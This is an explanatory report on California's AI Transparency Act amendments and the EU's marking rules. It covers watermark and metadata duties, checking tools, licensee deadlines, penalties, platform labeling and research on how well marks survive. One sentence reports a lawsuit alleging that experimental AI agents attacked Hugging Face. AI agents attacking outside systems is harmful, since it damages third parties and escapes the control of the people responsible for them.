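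Deployers, the organizations that use AI systems, must add the visible labels. They must disclose deepfakes, which the EU defines broadly to include places and events as well as people. A European news site that presented the fake flood as real would have to label it. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Commission's voluntary code, published in June, offers an optional icon for these labels and makes allowances for art and satire.

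California's AI Transparency Act does not require people who publish AI content to add the hidden mark, and SB 1000 removed the requirement that developers offer a visible label. The state has separate disclosure rules for some uses, such as campaign materials and advertisements.

Senator Josh Becker said that SB 1000 would align the Act with international rules, and academics quoted in his August press release described the EU's marking rules as "aligned" with California's. The academics were referring to marking and detection, where the two systems are close. Levee Labs could probably design one hidden mark for its pictures that satisfied both, though it would also have to mark its text before offering the system in Europe. But SB 1000 moved California further from the EU on visible labels.

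## The free checking tool, licensed systems and penalties

SB 1000 also requires developers to offer a free tool that reads their hidden marks, and it sets rules for businesses that license an AI system and then disable the marking. The penalty for most violations is still $5,000. As of early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued under the Act.

### What the tool must do

Suppose a woman in Sacramento sees the flood picture on a neighborhood website and suspects that Levee Labs' generator made it. Under the final text at CalMatters, Levee Labs must offer a free tool that lets her upload the file or paste a link to it. The tool must let her assess whether Levee Image created or altered the picture, and it must show any system provenance data it finds. If the mark is intact, she should learn which company and system made the picture, when, and whether the system created or only altered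 it.

The tool must also accept queries from other software, for example through an application programming interface (API). A newspaper could then set its photo software to check every picture readers send in.

The new name, "disclosure verification tool," is more accurate than the old one because the tool can look for a mark the developer added instead of inferring from the pixels whether a picture is AI-made. Eddan Katz of Encypher, a startup that helps verify digital content, made the same distinction at Becker's August news conference, Piedmont Exedra reported.

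Developers may put reasonable limits on access to deal with demonstrable security risks or prevent malicious use. Without limits, a forger could make small changes to a marked picture and check it after each one until the tool no longer found the mark. Levee Labs could make this harder by capping checks per hour. But a newspaper that checks hundreds of pictures may look much like a forger, and the Act does not say how low a cap can go.

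### What the tool cannot tell a user

As under the 2024 law, the tool has to recognize only its own developer's output, so the woman in Sacramento cannot tell from a negative result whether the flood happened. The tool must output any system provenance data it detects, so it might show her another company's mark if both companies use the same format.

The tool can return a negative result even for a picture from Levee Image. Somebody may have removed the mark, or the picture may date from before September 30, when Levee Labs' duty to add one began.

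SB 1000 extended the Act to small developers, which increased the number of tools a careful person might have to try. But it also lets a developer send users to a third party's tool instead of building its own, as long as that tool meets the same requirements, works with the developer's marks and is easy to find from within the generator. This makes compliance much easier for a two-person startup, which had to offer a tool as soon as the bill took effect. If many developers chose the same tool, one check would cover all of them, but the Act doesn't require them to do so.

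### The first test of the tools

Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, and the digital rights group WITNESS tested the available tools after the duty began on August 2. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* described the work as the first comprehensive census and evaluation of the tools, and called the number of companies that had to comply "both large and a little fuzzy."

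Gonzalez reported in Compliance Week that testers examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found that seven had no dedicated public detection tool. Among the rest, only one company's detector identified all the images from its own generator.

A missing tool looks like a clear violation, at least for a company with more than 1 million monthly users in August. After the test, SB 1000 allowed companies to comply by linking to a third party's tool, and some of the seven may have since done so.

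An unreliable tool is harder to challenge in court because the Act sets no minimum accuracy. Developers must collect feedback on how well their tools work and use the relevant parts in "any attempt to improve" them, but the Act does not require them to make an attempt. A prosecutor might do better to argue that the marks are defective, since the Act requires marks to be compatible with the tool.

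### Personal information

SB 1000 added an exception to the ban on showing personal information, for people who want credit for their work. An illustrator can agree to have her name included, but Levee Labs must first tell her what the tool may reveal and warn her that she cannot remove her name from copies already in circulation.

Senator Josh Becker promised more than this in August, when his press release said consumers would be able to determine where content came from and "in many cases, who created it." If "who" means a person, consumers will be able to identify only people who have consented.

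The Act also limits what Levee Labs may do with personal information about people who use the tool, or from the files they check. It may collect, use, keep, sell or share that information only as "strictly necessary" to comply with the Act. It could not, for example, keep someone's family photo to train its next model. The one exception is that it may use personal information to communicate with a user who has opted in.

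A related, oddly broad rule bars developers from requiring personal information for access to the tool or the AI system itself, beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with the Act. Read literally, this would stop an image generator from requiring an email address or a payment card, because complying with the Act requires neither. Legislators probably did not intend to ban paid subscriptions, and a court would look for a narrower reading, but the text does not provide one.

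### When a licensee disables the mark

Many businesses build products on AI systems they license from the developer. Suppose Delta Prints, another fictional company, licenses Levee Image for a postcard app and changes the software so that it no longer adds the mark. If Levee Labs finds out at 9 a.m. on Monday, October 5, 2026, the Act sets the following timetable.

| When | Who must act | What the Act requires |
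|---|---|---|
| When granting the license | Levee Labs | Tell Delta Prints about its duties under the Act |
| By 9 a.m. on Thursday, October 8 (72 hours after discovery) | Levee Labs | End Delta Prints' right to use the system, or send it a warning |
| By 9 a.m. on Monday, October 12 (96 hours after a warning sent at the last moment) | Delta Prints | Restore compliance or stop using and offering the system, and tell Levee Labs which it did |
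| Afterward, with no stated deadline | Levee Labs | Report Delta Prints to the attorney general if it did not reply, or replied that it had done neither |

Delta Prints could therefore distribute unmarked pictures for a week after Levee Labs discovered the problem without anyone reporting it to the state.

The 2024 law gave the developer 96 hours to revoke the license and did not allow a warning instead. A spring draft of SB 1000 cut the period to 48 hours, and the June draft set it at 72. The August 21 amendments added the warning, which Assembly staff called a "notice-and-cure" provision suited to common licensing practices. They also replaced compulsory license terms with a notice of the licensee's duties.

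A warning is more practical than automatic termination, because a licensee may have disabled the mark by mistake, and ending its license could shut down a product that many people use. A warning also leaves a record. If Levee Labs chooses termination, the Act does not require it to tell the attorney general.

The June draft required a licensee to stop using the system once the developer ended its license, but the final text imposes that duty only on a licensee that "receives a notice," which seems to mean the warning. If Levee Labs ends the license without a warning and Delta Prints keeps using a copy on its own servers, Levee Labs can sue for breach of contract, but it is unclear whether Delta Prints has broken this part of the Act.

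### No duty to monitor

SB 1000 states that developers such as Levee Labs need not "monitor, investigate, or otherwise inquire into" what licensees do with a system. The 72-hour period starts only when a developer knows that an "identifiable" licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies.

This rule spares developers from inspecting their customers' software, but it also gives them a reason not to look, since a developer that never checks its licensees' pictures will rarely have to warn anyone. Outsiders can change that by sending the developer evidence. If a reporter emails Levee Labs an unmarked postcard and shows that Delta Prints' app made it, Levee Labs would struggle to claim it didn't know.

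The rule most affects openly downloadable models. Their developers often publish a general license with the files and do not know who downloads them. A developer can put the required notice in the license, but it cannot warn anonymous downloaders or take back copies from their computers.

A downloader who removes the marking code and offers the altered generator to the public probably becomes a covered provider and has to add marks. A downloader who runs it privately, makes fake flood pictures and posts them is not offering a generator to anyone. Even if he removed the marks to deceive people, he does not seem to violate the Act unless the developer identifies and warns him.

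The rule against knowingly hosting models that add no marks starts in January and should make altered models harder to find on the large hosting sites. It will not affect copies people have already downloaded, or models that add a mark by default but let users switch it off.

### What TechNet asked for

TechNet, a technology trade group, supported SB 1000 but asked for three further changes in June, after the developer had become responsible for terminating noncompliant licensees within 72 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted TechNet's letter.

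It did not get the exemption for business customers. The final text reduces developers' risk of liability because they do not have to monitor licensees, but some risk remains because their own publicly accessible systems must still add the mark.

TechNet also wanted the bill to let developers use more "operational data" to maintain and improve their checking tools, saying it relied too heavily on user feedback. This request also failed, as the August amendments left the "strictly necessary" limit unchanged. But the limit covers only personal information, so Levee Labs can still count how often its tool fails on compressed files, as long as it does not keep information about the people who submitted them.

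TechNet had more success in asking that licensees have their own duties. It objected that the bill put "the burden of policing downstream compliance on model developers." Under the final text, a licensee that receives a warning must correct the problem or stop, and must report back. The developer must still send the warning and report a licensee that ignores it, but the attorney general then takes over.

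### Penalties

The penalty is a fixed $5,000 per violation. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for it, in a civil case. If they win, the defendant must also pay their reasonable legal costs. Piedmont Exedra incorrectly reported that fines were "up to" $5,000 per violation and that district attorneys could bring charges.

Each day still counts separately for developers, but the Act doesn't say whether several failures on the same day also count separately. If Levee Labs added no marks and offered no checking tool for 30 days, and its 40,000 users made one picture each in that time, a court could calculate the penalty in at least three ways.

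| What counts as a violation | Calculation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each day | 30 × $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Each neglected duty on each day | 2 × 30 × $5,000 | $300,000 |
| Each unmarked picture | 40,000 × $5,000 | $200 million |

The third reading is the least plausible. If every picture were a violation, legislators would have had little reason to count each day as one too, and the penalty would bankrupt almost any small company. The first two readings are closer in plausibility because the mark and the tool are separate duties in separate sections of the Act.

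On the first reading, the penalty may be too low to matter to the largest developers. A full year of noncompliance would cost a developer $1,825,000 plus legal costs, regardless of its number of users. An early draft of AB 2713 would have raised the penalty slightly, to $5,500, according to CalMatters (2026), but the final bill changed only the platforms' duties.

Licensees may now owe the $5,000 as well. The 2025 version of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), had a clause that let public lawyers seek an injunction and legal fees against a licensee that kept using a system after losing its license. SB 1000 deleted that clause, leaving the general penalty for any "violator." But the rule that counts each day separately does not mention licensees, so if Delta Prints ignored a warning for 30 days, it could argue that it owed $5,000 in total,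 unless it had altered the system enough to count as a developer.

The $50,000 penalty for falsely claiming that a system is designed primarily as assistive technology also applies per day, so 30 days would cost $1.5 million. The penalty is this large because the false claim could let a developer avoid the whole Act.

This higher penalty and the exemption both expire on January 1, 2029. The ban on false claims remains, but it will then have no penalty of its own, because the $5,000 penalty expressly does not apply to it. A developer could still owe $5,000 a day for inaccurate marks if it put the false claim in its hidden marks, but apparently not if it made the claim only in its advertising.

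### The bar on earlier lawsuits

SB 1000 legalized some conduct that violated the Act in August, so it stops any lawsuit over that conduct brought before September 30. For example, a suit against a large developer for not offering visible labels would have to end, but a suit over missing hidden marks could continue because those are still required.

The clause does not mention new lawsuits over old conduct. A literal reading would let a city attorney sue in December 2026 over a visible label that was missing in August, even though the same suit would have had to stop if filed in September. A court would probably not accept such a strange result.

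### Enforcement since August 2

The Act's duties began to apply on August 2. Several headlines and articles that month described this as California "enforcing" the Act, but ComplexDiscovery's *California's AI Transparency Act Arrives Alongside Europe's Article 50* still listed the first enforcement move among the events to watch for. On August 3, neither Meta nor Google answered Piedmont Exedra's questions about whether it was complying.

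The California attorney general has since sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, in a case unrelated to marking images. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of failing to contain experimental AI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July.

Four months is a short time to investigate and sue a company, and until September 30 public lawyers had good reason to wait because SB 1000 was about to change the rules. Money remains a problem, since the Legislature expected enforcement to cost the state Department of Justice little. Local lawyers could act first, as they have in other AI cases. The Assembly committee's analysis cites a 2024 lawsuit by San Francisco's city attorney over websites that make fake nude images.

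Private citizens cannot sue under the Act. WilmerHale found that, of the session's AI and privacy bills, only SB 1119, the companion chatbot law, gave them a new right to sue, and only for children who suffer actual harm, or their parents. Someone who discovers that a developer has no checking tool can complain to a government lawyer. SB 1000 requires the attorney general to set up a way to receive reports, but only from developers about their licensees, and it sets no deadline for doing so.

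## What large online platforms must detect and show

From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must check the content people post for provenance data and tell users what they find. AB 2713 (final text at CalMatters) sets the final form of these duties and addresses a complaint from copyright owners.

### One video, from upload to viewer

Suppose Levee Labs also offers a video generator, Levee Video. On January 4, 2027, a man uses it to make a 20-second clip of floodwater pouring through downtown Sacramento. The file contains Levee Labs' hidden mark, in this case a signed record in a standard format. He posts the clip on Riverfront, a fictional social network with 5 million monthly users.

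Riverfront must first detect whether the clip has provenance data, which software can do when the file is uploaded. The duty applies to all content "distributed on the large online platform," with no exception for older posts. Read literally, it covers videos uploaded years ago, though Riverfront can't detect any provenance data it deleted from them at the time.

Next, Riverfront's interface must reliably indicate whether the data identifies the clip as made by AI, substantially altered by AI, or captured by a camera or other recording device. It must also show the name of the AI system or device and whether there is a digital signature. A notice under the clip could read "Made with AI (Levee Video). Signed record available."

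The Act does not prescribe the wording or position of this notice. A draft considered in July 2025, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853* (2025), required a conspicuous label that included the AI system's version number. The final law requires platforms only to make the information "clearly and conspicuously available," so a platform might argue that a small icon opening a panel is enough.

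Finally, Riverfront must let viewers inspect the system provenance data itself, which for this clip includes the version number, time and date. It needs only to display the data in its own interface, link to a website or app that displays it, or let viewers download it.

The interface must show whether a signature exists, but the Act does not expressly require the platform to check that it is valid. A forger could edit Levee Labs' record to name a news agency's camera. The signature would no longer match the record, but it would still be in the file. The best argument that Riverfront must check the signature is that the Act uses the word "reliably," and a notice based on an invalid signature is not reliable.

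Another problem is that the Act does not define "substantially altered." Developers must mark every AI edit beyond a minor modification, but the mark need only show that the system altered the content, not how much. If AI replaced one gray cloud in a real video, Riverfront may be unable to tell from the mark whether the change was substantial. The easiest course is to show the same notice for every alteration, which would make some nearly untouched videos look suspect.

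### How the 2026 wording differs

The table compares the final rules with the 2025 text in CalMatters' *AB 853*.

| Subject | 2025 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Data the platform must look for | Data embedded in or attached to content | Also data "otherwise associated with" content |
| What the interface must indicate | That AI made or substantially altered the content, or a device captured it | Whether the data identifies the content that way |
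| What users get if the platform chooses the download option | A copy of the content with its data | The data alone |
| Where the ban on knowingly removing data applies | Content uploaded to or distributed on the platform | Also content downloaded from the platform |
| Personal information | No specific rule | No duty to keep it, display it or let users download it |
| Data in nonstandard formats | No duty to detect it, offer it for inspection or preserve it | No duty to take any action |

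The words "otherwise associated with" matter because a hidden mark may hold only a link to a web page with the required information. Under the 2025 wording, Riverfront could have argued that the page was neither in the file nor attached to it. The new wording would have had little effect without SB 1000's new definition of provenance data. The Act's old definition covered only data embedded in content or included in its metadata. The new one, in the SB 1000 text at CalMatters, covers information about a file's origin and history wherever it is stored, if it is in a standard format.

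It is unclear how far a platform must search for associated data. Platforms can easily follow a link inside the file, but searching outside databases for a record that matches a clip with no link is much harder, and the Act does not specify whether they must try.

AB 2713 mostly tidies the drafting of the rule on nonstandard formats. AB 853 repeated the condition about standards in several places, while AB 2713 puts it in one clause that covers every platform duty. On August 21, legislators made the clause slightly stricter for platforms by adding the words "or interoperable." Riverfront therefore cannot ignore a mark just because it doesn't follow a standard exactly, if the mark still works with that standard.

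Platforms may have to detect formats other than C2PA's. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, told legislators in 2025 that its own standard could also support consistent labeling of AI content. A platform could dispute whether a less common format is "widely adopted," and the Act does not specify how many users or companies a format needs to qualify.

The association opposed AB 853, arguing that it "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available." TechNet also opposed the bill. Nobody registered opposition to AB 2713, which passed the Senate 40–0 on August 27 and the Assembly 78–0 the next day.

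### Personal information

The August 21 amendments added the clause on personal information to fix a problem legislators had created in April. The committee had proposed letting users download only "system provenance data," but the version legislators adopted said "any provenance data," which can include a name or an account. A platform that chose the download option might therefore have had to reveal who posted a video. The clause says that the platform does not have to.

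This protection is weaker than one in the July 2025 draft, which would have barred platforms from retaining personal provenance data. This part of the final Act does not prohibit Riverfront from keeping or displaying a photographer's name.

The clause also applies only to the duties to detect data, display it and let users inspect it, not to the ban on removing data, which covers digital signatures. The Act defines a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the information. If a freelance photographer signs her record in her own name, Riverfront does not have to display her name, but it may have to leave her signature in the file. It cannot easily remove only her name, because editing a signed record invalidates the signature.

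### What the ban on removal covers

Under AB 853, a platform could arguably have kept the mark in the copy it displayed but removed it from the copies users saved. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit that supported AB 2713, wrote that the new bill "closes this gap." The ban now applies when a viewer saves the flood clip with Riverfront's download button. It does not require Riverfront to have such a button or apply to a viewer who records the clip from her screen.

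A platform breaks this rule only if it removes the data "knowingly." Suppose Riverfront compresses every upload to save space, and its engineers know the compression program deletes metadata. A court would probably consider that knowing removal, even if no employee looked at the flood clip. Otherwise a platform could avoid the ban by automating the deletion.

Riverfront would have a better defense if no available method could preserve the data, because the ban applies only "to the extent technically feasible." The defense might help with a fragile watermark that compression destroys. It would be weaker for metadata, which a program can copy from the old file to the new one, although a signature tied to the exact original file may not match the compressed version. The duties to detect and display data have no such limit, so a platform cannot avoid them by claiming the work is too difficult.

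The California Governor's summary of AB 2713 describes it as a ban on deleting watermarks, omitting these limits and the restriction to large platforms. Watermarks in nonstandard formats have no protection. The summary also attributes the ban to the 2026 bill, although AB 853 had already created it and AB 2713 only extended it to downloads.

The July 2025 draft of AB 853 came closer to the governor's description because it would have barred companies from offering software or services designed mainly to remove hidden marks. Legislators deleted that rule before they passed the bill, so the Act still does not prohibit selling watermark removers.

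The law requires Riverfront to distinguish content that AI made or substantially altered from content that a device captured. The governor's summary also says that access to metadata will make it easier to tell whether content is "AI- or user-generated," but those categories can overlap. The flood clip, for example, was made with AI by a Riverfront user.

### The piracy complaint

Assemblymember Buffy Wicks introduced AB 2713 in February as a minor change to the rules on pleadings in civil lawsuits. On March 19 she replaced that text with the proposed $5,500 penalty. On April 6 she dropped the penalty and turned to a complaint from copyright owners.

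The complaint was about the download option in AB 853, which let a platform comply by letting users download content with its provenance data attached. Copyright owners had told Wicks privately that this would make online piracy easier, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026). If Riverfront chose that option, a fan who wanted to inspect a music video's provenance data could save the whole video.

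AB 853 required platforms to let a user inspect the data "by any of the following means," which were displaying the data, linking to it, or offering a download. Platforms therefore did not have to offer downloads, but a user might have claimed the right to choose the method. AB 2713 settles this by stating that the platform "may satisfy this requirement" by any of the three.

Wicks' first solution was to make downloads "subject to any applicable federal copyright laws." This added little, because a state cannot override federal copyright law. It also left platforms to work out which of millions of videos their users could lawfully save.

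The committee's amendments, which Wicks accepted in April, addressed the complaint. A platform that chooses the download option now provides the provenance data without the video, and the data must be in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content. Otherwise, someone could download the record of a genuine news video and add it to a fake one. A plain-text report would probably meet the format requirement.

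The change makes it harder for people to check a video themselves. A journalist with the original file could run her own software to test whether the signature matches the video. If she has only Riverfront's report, she has to trust that Riverfront read the record correctly. If Riverfront lets users download videos, the extended ban on removal should preserve the record in her copy, but Riverfront does not have to offer downloads.

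The amendments seem to have satisfied the copyright owners. The California State Assembly's *AB 2713* (2026), an analysis of the amended bill for the Assembly's first floor vote, listed no supporters, but by mid-June the Motion Picture Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Entertainment Union Coalition had all registered support.

### When a file arrives without a mark

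Suppose the man who made the flood clip uploads a screen recording of it, which has no metadata or readable watermark. Riverfront checks the file and finds no provenance data. Its interface must make clear "whether" content has provenance data, so read literally, the law requires Riverfront to tell viewers that this clip has none. But a platform might argue that viewers can infer this when no notice appears.

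Riverfront does not have to do anything more, such as analyze the pixels for signs of AI, question the uploader or limit the clip's spread. The version of AB 2713 that the Assembly first passed was less clear, because it required an interface that "reliably indicates whether content was generated or substantially altered" by AI. A prosecutor could have argued that a platform must judge even an unmarked file correctly. The August amendments removed that argument by requiring the interface to indicate only what the data identifies.

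Viewers will learn little in 2027 from a notice that reads "No provenance data found." California does not require phones and cameras to add marks until 2028, and then only for newly produced models, so the notice could appear under a real video of a flood as well as a fake one. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's AI Transparency Act (CAITA) May be Amended* (2025) that the Act could create "a false sense of security" for skilled deceivers to exploit. The firm also expected platforms to face new costs for storing, managing and securing the data.

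### Meta's new labeling rules

When the developers' duties began in August, Senator Josh Becker said websites and social media would "look much the same." The platform duties should be easier to notice, because users will no longer have to find a checking tool to learn what a mark contains.

On December 2, a month before the duties start, Meta announced its own labeling rule. People who post realistic AI-generated images, video or audio on Instagram and Facebook must label it, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. If Meta detects an unlabeled post, it will limit the post's reach and notify the creator, who can add the label or request a review. If an account repeatedly breaks the rule, Meta will also stop recommending it to new audiences. Cartoons, other obviously unreal content and images with minimal edits need no label.

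Images are the main addition. Meta's earlier guidance required labels on realistic video and audio but exempted images. Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* that the change puts "more onus on creators."

AB 2713 makes the platform responsible instead. Meta's rule could apply to the unmarked flood clip, which the California law does not cover, but only if the uploader discloses using AI or Meta detects it. Harrison Dupré questioned whether Meta would enforce the rule effectively, given how much AI-generated material its platforms already carry.

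Two other Meta practices are closer to the California duties. In 2024 the company promised to label images when it could detect "industry standard indicators" that AI had made them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis. Instagram also labels content "Captured with a camera" after verifying that it came from one, according to the news aggregator AiSeek's *Instagram will require disclosure of realistic AI‑generated images and videos* (2026). But in January, a label that says only "AI" will not be enough for a marked file, because Instagram will also have to name the system that made the file, say whether there is a digital signature and let viewers inspect the data.

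## Whether the marks survive and whether people use them

California's scheme works only if a mark is still in the file when somebody looks for it and a platform then shows people what the mark contains. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the best invisible watermarks survived nearly all ordinary editing. Metadata, which platforms can read most easily, often disappeared when people posted a file. When researchers uploaded AI-generated files to four big platforms in September 2026, the platforms labeled 61% of them.

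### How well watermarks survive

*SynthID-Image* (2025) reports Google's own test of a version of SynthID, its invisible watermark. Researchers marked 10,000 photos and applied 30 everyday changes, including compression, filters, rotation and added text. They set the detector to wrongly flag about one unmarked photo in 1,000. The detector found the watermark in 99.98% of the altered photos, and in 99.72% with each change at its harshest setting.

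Seven other watermarks, all free to download, did worse, with average detection rates between 66% and 91%. After the harshest combinations of edits, the detector found SynthID in 98% of pictures, the best of the seven in 56% and the other six in less than a third. Whether a mark is "extraordinarily difficult to remove" therefore depends heavily on which watermark the developer uses. If Levee Labs chose a weak free watermark, it could have trouble arguing that nothing better was "technically feasible," especially if Google or another company would license a stronger one to it.

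A different watermark, made by Meta, also did well in an academic test. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) marked 500 AI-generated images and made three altered copies of each: one compressed, one cropped by 10% and one put through a simulated screenshot. They reported classifying every image correctly, which required detecting the watermark in all 1,500 copies.

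These results show that the best watermarks survive screenshots and compression. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1000 said that common screenshot tools and compression software could strip watermarks "relatively easily," but that applies to weak watermarks.

Reading the data in a watermark is harder than detecting the watermark. The SynthID version in Google's test carries 136 bits, enough for about 17 letters. It could hold a picture's unique identifier, but not everything that SB 1000 requires. The software read 99.6% of the bits correctly on average, or about one wrong bit for every two pictures. After the harshest combinations of edits, it got about 14 of the 136 wrong. Developers can add codes that correct some errors, but Google left those codes out of this test. Even with them, software might detect the watermark in a badly degraded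 picture but fail to recover the identifier.

There is less evidence from pictures in circulation. For *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, Ali (2026) collected images from X that people had apparently made with an OpenAI generator in late April. OpenAI's checker found SynthID, a watermark the company adopted from Google, in 36 of 200 images.

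That figure is not a survival rate, because OpenAI was still introducing the watermark. None of the 145 images posted before April 25 had it, compared with 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. The other 19 may have lost their watermarks or never had them.

All these tests concern ordinary handling, and deliberate removal is harder to prevent. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), discusses California's law by name and concludes that making marks "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" is not technically feasible. According to the report, novices can already remove visible marks, and sophisticated attackers can remove even the best invisible ones. Microsoft has an interest in a lenient standard because the Act covers its image generators. But Google, which has the strongest results, also concedes that a perfectly secure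 watermark may be impossible.

The Act requires marks to last only as far as is technically feasible, which in practice probably means they must survive cropping, compression and screenshots. That would prevent most accidental loss but would not stop a determined forger.

### What happens to metadata

None of the AI images that Ali checked had C2PA metadata, because X removes it when people upload a file. Other platforms remove it too. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) posted AI-generated files to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on September 21, then downloaded the copies the platforms let them save. Most of the original provenance signals were gone, and the ones that remained were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can read.

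The ban on large platforms knowingly removing the data, which starts in January, directly addresses this failure. TikTok already writes its own AI labels into the files users download, in both ordinary metadata and C2PA's format, which weakens any defense that keeping the data in downloads is not feasible.

The ban does not apply to users. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a user can easily remove signed metadata before posting, and that a platform could deter this only by treating missing metadata as suspicious. Doing so would be unfair unless genuine pictures had metadata too.

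Watermarks could fill part of this gap, but platforms may have no duty to read a company's private watermark. If so, a platform could check a screenshot only for metadata, which the screenshot has removed, and ignore the watermark, the mark most likely to survive.

Developers can reduce the problem by using both a watermark and an attached record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes how software can use a watermark to find a fuller record stored elsewhere after the attached copy has disappeared. AB 2713's rule on associated data might then require platforms to look for the stored record.

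### How often detectors flag real pictures

Watermark detectors rarely flag real photographs as watermarked. Ali ran 200 old Flickr photographs through OpenAI's SynthID checker and it flagged none, though with a sample that small, the true error rate could be as high as 1.8%. Even at Google's target of one error in 1,000, a platform that checked a million unmarked photographs a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

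Classifiers, which look for signs of AI in the picture itself instead of a mark, vary much more. Ali tested three free ones on 2,000 real photographs and 2,000 AI images:

| Classifier | Real photographs wrongly flagged | AI images caught |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 model | 16.8% | 85.0% |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv2 combination | 5.5% | 79.1% |
| Community Forensics | 0.1% | 7.5% |

A commercial classifier from Hive did better on a smaller sample, catching 84% of 200 AI images without flagging any of 200 real ones. A platform that used the first classifier on everything would mislabel about one in six real photographs. These results support the Legislature's decision to require platforms to read marks but not to judge whether unmarked files are AI-generated.

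People may have little recourse when a platform wrongly labels their work as AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal such labels. YouTube now lets creators remove a label that its internal detection system added, but not one based on more reliable signals, according to Rijsbosch and colleagues.

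### How many generators mark their output

Before the duties began, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* and found that 19 (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking. Invisible watermarks were rarer, and *AI Watermarking* (2026) names only Google, Meta and Amazon as companies known to have deployed them by September 2025.

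Marking has since become more common, at least among popular systems. In the September 2026 upload test, 15 of 17 files from ten generators had a machine-readable signal. The other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark. Google's tool found SynthID in files from OpenAI and Runway as well as in Google's own. Competing companies already mark their files, which supports the Act's assumption that marking is technically feasible.

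The laws may have caused some of the change. When Indicator tested checking tools in August, it noted that some companies had not publicly committed to watermarking until the California and European rules took effect.

But findings from ten popular generators are weak evidence about the many small ones that SB 1000 added to the Act, or about altered models that people run on their own computers. If the maker of a fake-image app ignores the law, the app's files will have no mark for a platform to read or preserve. Only enforcement against the maker, or against a site that knowingly hosts its model, can address this problem.

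### How much platforms label

Indicator has twice posted AI-generated files to platforms that had promised to label them. In its first audit, in October 2025, it published 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labeled 169 (33%). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools.

Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* (March 2026) describes the second audit, in which a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table compares those results with the September test by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

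| Platform | Labeled in March 2026 | Labeled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |

The apparent improvement may be partly due to differences in method. The September researchers used more generators but only one image and one video from each, and posted everything from new accounts on a single day. TikTok also missed both OpenAI files, even though they had C2PA records and SynthID watermarks.

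Of the 23 uploads that went unlabeled in September, 18 had a machine-readable signal. AB 2713's detection duty should cover many of these failures starting in January.

The new duty should also help with mismatched formats. Meta AI marks its images with a metadata tag from the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. In Indicator's March audit, Instagram recognized some of these images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*. Because the tag comes from an established standards body, a large platform would struggle to justify ignoring it in 2027.

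### Deepfakes that other people posted

Auditors who upload their own files leave the marks intact, but someone trying to deceive people may not. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also studied posts already on the four platforms. They collected 10,722 in late August, mostly by searching for words such as "flood," "war" and "trump," and examined 500 by hand.

Among the 400 posts from searches on risky subjects, the researchers identified 43 deepfakes under the European Union's definition. Only 14 of them (33%) had a platform label. In the wider sample, deepfakes with a visible view count had a median of 160,000 views.

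The true labeling rate could be higher or lower, because the sample was small and the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only when they saw clear signs. They probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had judged genuine or unclear turned out to have AI labels.

Still, labeling was less common here than in the upload test. AB 2713 would address the failure of a platform that overlooked a mark in one of the 29 unlabeled deepfakes, but the platform would have nothing to detect if the poster had removed the mark or the generator had never added one. The study could not determine how many of the 29 fell into each group.

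Older audits also found patchy labeling. The research group AI Forensics examined search results from June 2025 and found labels on about half of the AI content on TikTok and 23% of that on Instagram, although the Instagram figure is based on only 13 posts.

### Whether a notice can be reliable

The Microsoft report shows how hard it can be to meet AB 2713's "reliably indicates" standard. Its researchers listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a file with a signed C2PA record, a watermark and a fingerprint (a code computed from the picture and stored in a database). Only 20 of the combinations justified high confidence.

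All 20 depended on a valid signed record that matched the exact file. The record includes a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's data. Nemecek and colleagues note that recompressing a picture breaks the match even if the picture looks the same. A platform can avoid this by checking the record before it compresses the upload. But if a viewer saves the compressed copy and posts it elsewhere, the next platform may be unable to verify the original record.

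Young and colleagues also warn that California's rule may make notices less reliable by requiring platforms to show any provenance data that follows a standard format. Some standard metadata, including IPTC's, is often unsigned, so anyone can edit it. The rule would make YouTube read Meta AI's tag, but it could also make YouTube show a false tag that somebody had typed into a real photograph. Platforms could reduce this risk by showing signed and unsigned information differently, as the report recommends.

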